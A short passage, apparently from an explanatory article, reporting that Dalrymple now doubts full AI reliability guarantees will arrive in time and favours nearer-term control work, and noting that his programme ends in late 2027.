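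Dalrymple has become more cautious. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to the *Guardian*, reports his view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time. He thinks technical work to control and limit the harm is more realistic for now. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Even if all eight cybersecurity projects succeed, they will not show whether anyone can produce models of large physical systems that are both correct and useful.
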